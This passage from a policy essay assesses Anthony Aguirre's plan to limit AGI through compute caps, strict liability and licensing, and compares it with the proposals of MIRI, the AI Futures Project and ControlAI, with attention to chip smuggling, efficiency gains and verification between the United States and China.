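Aguirre's main short-term tool is strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if nobody can prove it was at fault. It would apply to systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre hopes companies would then choose not to build AGI until they could make it safe.

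Licensing would follow, under rules set out in the appendixes. A company could train an AGI below the caps if its national authority first approved a safety and security plan. To deploy it, the company would need to guarantee that the risk of major harm was below an authorized level, and the system would need an off-switch that nobody could remove.

These rules might work well within a country, but a rival would find them hard to check. Beijing could learn from compute reports that an American company had used 10²⁶ FLOP, but not whether the resulting model was autonomous or whether American regulators had examined it honestly. Washington would similarly doubt whether a Chinese court would be willing to ruin one of China's leading AI companies. Liability is also a poor way to restrain a secret military project, since victims may never learn that it exists.

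Aguirre wants to bring these measures to the international level eventually, and suggests that international agencies might review safety cases. That review seems to me too important to leave until the end. If AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, as he argues, rivals most need to check on each other before anyone reaches the caps. An AGI could also discover better algorithms, which would make the caps less useful.

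### Would controlling the chips be enough?

China is the biggest exception to Aguirre's claim that a few companies control the supply. It is rapidly improving its own AI chips, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official responsible for export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. If each were half as fast as an H100, that many would be enough to reach Aguirre's speed cap.

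The United States and its allies couldn't impose the caps on China by controlling Nvidia, TSMC and ASML alone. Beijing would also have to regulate Huawei, as the proposed treaty would require. Each country would then depend on security features in chips the other had designed, and its own engineers would want to examine them closely.

Smuggling is another problem. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Scher and colleagues point out that new security features wouldn't help with chips already in use if their owners refused to install updates. They think inspectors would have to find the existing chips and have physical access to them, which is a much larger job than getting a handful of companies to cooperate. Intelligence agencies could help by looking at power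 consumption, sales records and tips from whistleblowers.

The caps would also become less effective as AI became more efficient. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, a result that took 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 6.4 × 10²⁵ after three years. After about five years it would take less than 10²⁵, and developers wouldn't have to report it. Scher and colleagues use a faster rate, threefold a year, and warn that progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

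Other changes would make enforcement harder. *Beyond Compute* describes methods for training a model across scattered computers, which are harder to monitor than one large data center. It also notes that newer models can perform better by reasoning for longer, so training compute is a less reliable measure of what they can do. Aguirre's limits partly address longer reasoning because they also cover the compute a model uses when it runs.

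The agency could keep lowering the caps, but it would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Aguirre expects objections about privacy, and says the agency would need to see only how much computation was happening, not the data or the models. That answer is reasonable while the rules apply to large data centers, but it would be much less reassuring if they reached ordinary computers. He acknowledges these limits and presents the caps as a way to gain time. They might give governments several years, but probably not decades.

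### Three other plans

MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research as well as compute to address the efficiency problem. Kokotajlo and Larsen recommended a decade-long delay in July 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind that proposal, calls its plan a "verified slowdown," and its *AI 2040* describes the plan as a story about how the next 14 years could go well. An older plan, *A Narrow Path*, comes from the nonprofit ControlAI, whose founder Andrea Miotti discussed it in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

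| Plan | Main limit | Scope | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | No AI above 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Superintelligence by treaty, AGI mainly by national law | Chip controls, national law and export controls |
| Scher and colleagues | No new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and approval needed above 10²² | Training and some AI research | Inspections and sanctions, then disruption of dangerous projects |
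| AI Futures Project | Slow, joint progress, with superintelligence delayed to 2040 | AI research, which becomes public | Shared monitoring and the threat of destroying compute |
| *A Narrow Path* | Outright prohibitions | All frontier AI development, inside one international body | Strong international institutions |

MIRI's proposed agreement would limit training to 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand times lower than Aguirre's limit and less than the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models. The agreement would also ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, a group of 16 would need roughly two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so secret training would be very slow.

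The research ban is the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, so governments could watch for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. But it is much easier to count chips than to know what a researcher is thinking, and each government would be reluctant to let the other question its best scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up America's lead and could be open to authoritarian abuse. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting to stop AI before it can automate AI research, which could still happen under Aguirre's caps.

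In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights," the numbers that make up a trained model. In the scenario, the two countries also adopt "mutually assured compute destruction," so a country that breaks the deal can expect to lose its chips. This is similar to the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on, but the agreement and shared information are meant to make sabotage less likely.

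Open research would give China a good reason to join, whereas Aguirre's plan offers it little beyond safety and access to chips. But open research would also make the deal harder to sell in America. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the concessions most attractive to China are the ones Washington is most likely to reject, while a deal that protected America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. The same objection applies to Aguirre's caps, because China could catch up with the United States once American developers reached them. Another critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the AI 2040 plan explains how to make compute visible but lacks procedures for making decisions.

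*A Narrow Path* would place all frontier development under one international body, so rivals wouldn't have to trust each other's licensing systems. Aguirre endorses the plan but says it would take even more political will and coordination than his own. He is surely right, since the United States would have to hand over its most valuable AI work to an organization it didn't control.

### What Aguirre has proposed since

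Aguirre returned to the subject in May 2026 with *A Better Path*, a series of essays about building AI tools that people can control. According to the announcement that Donline (2026) reposted, the series still proposes compute governance to block superintelligence, and also explores what "a viable international coordination path" would look like. Mostly, the emphasis has changed. Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a podcast episode about the series, presents international cooperation alongside liability, access limits and outside guardrails. Neither description mentions new compute caps or a replacement for the four-step route to a treaty.

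In September 2026, as world leaders discussed AI at the UN, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) called on every country to act immediately. He asked for licensing, liability for companies and their executives, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. He also asked countries to bar companies that can't meet basic safety requirements from their markets. His list doesn't include a compute cap or treaty, but he didn't withdraw the earlier proposal.

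These demands are easier to start on, because a country can close its market without waiting for Washington or Beijing. That is useful because Trump, as the statement notes, has rejected any international scheme to govern AI. But losing customers abroad wouldn't necessarily stop a company from building AGI at home. Aguirre made the same criticism of the EU's AI Act in 2025, saying it could keep dangerous systems off the European market but couldn't prevent their development elsewhere.
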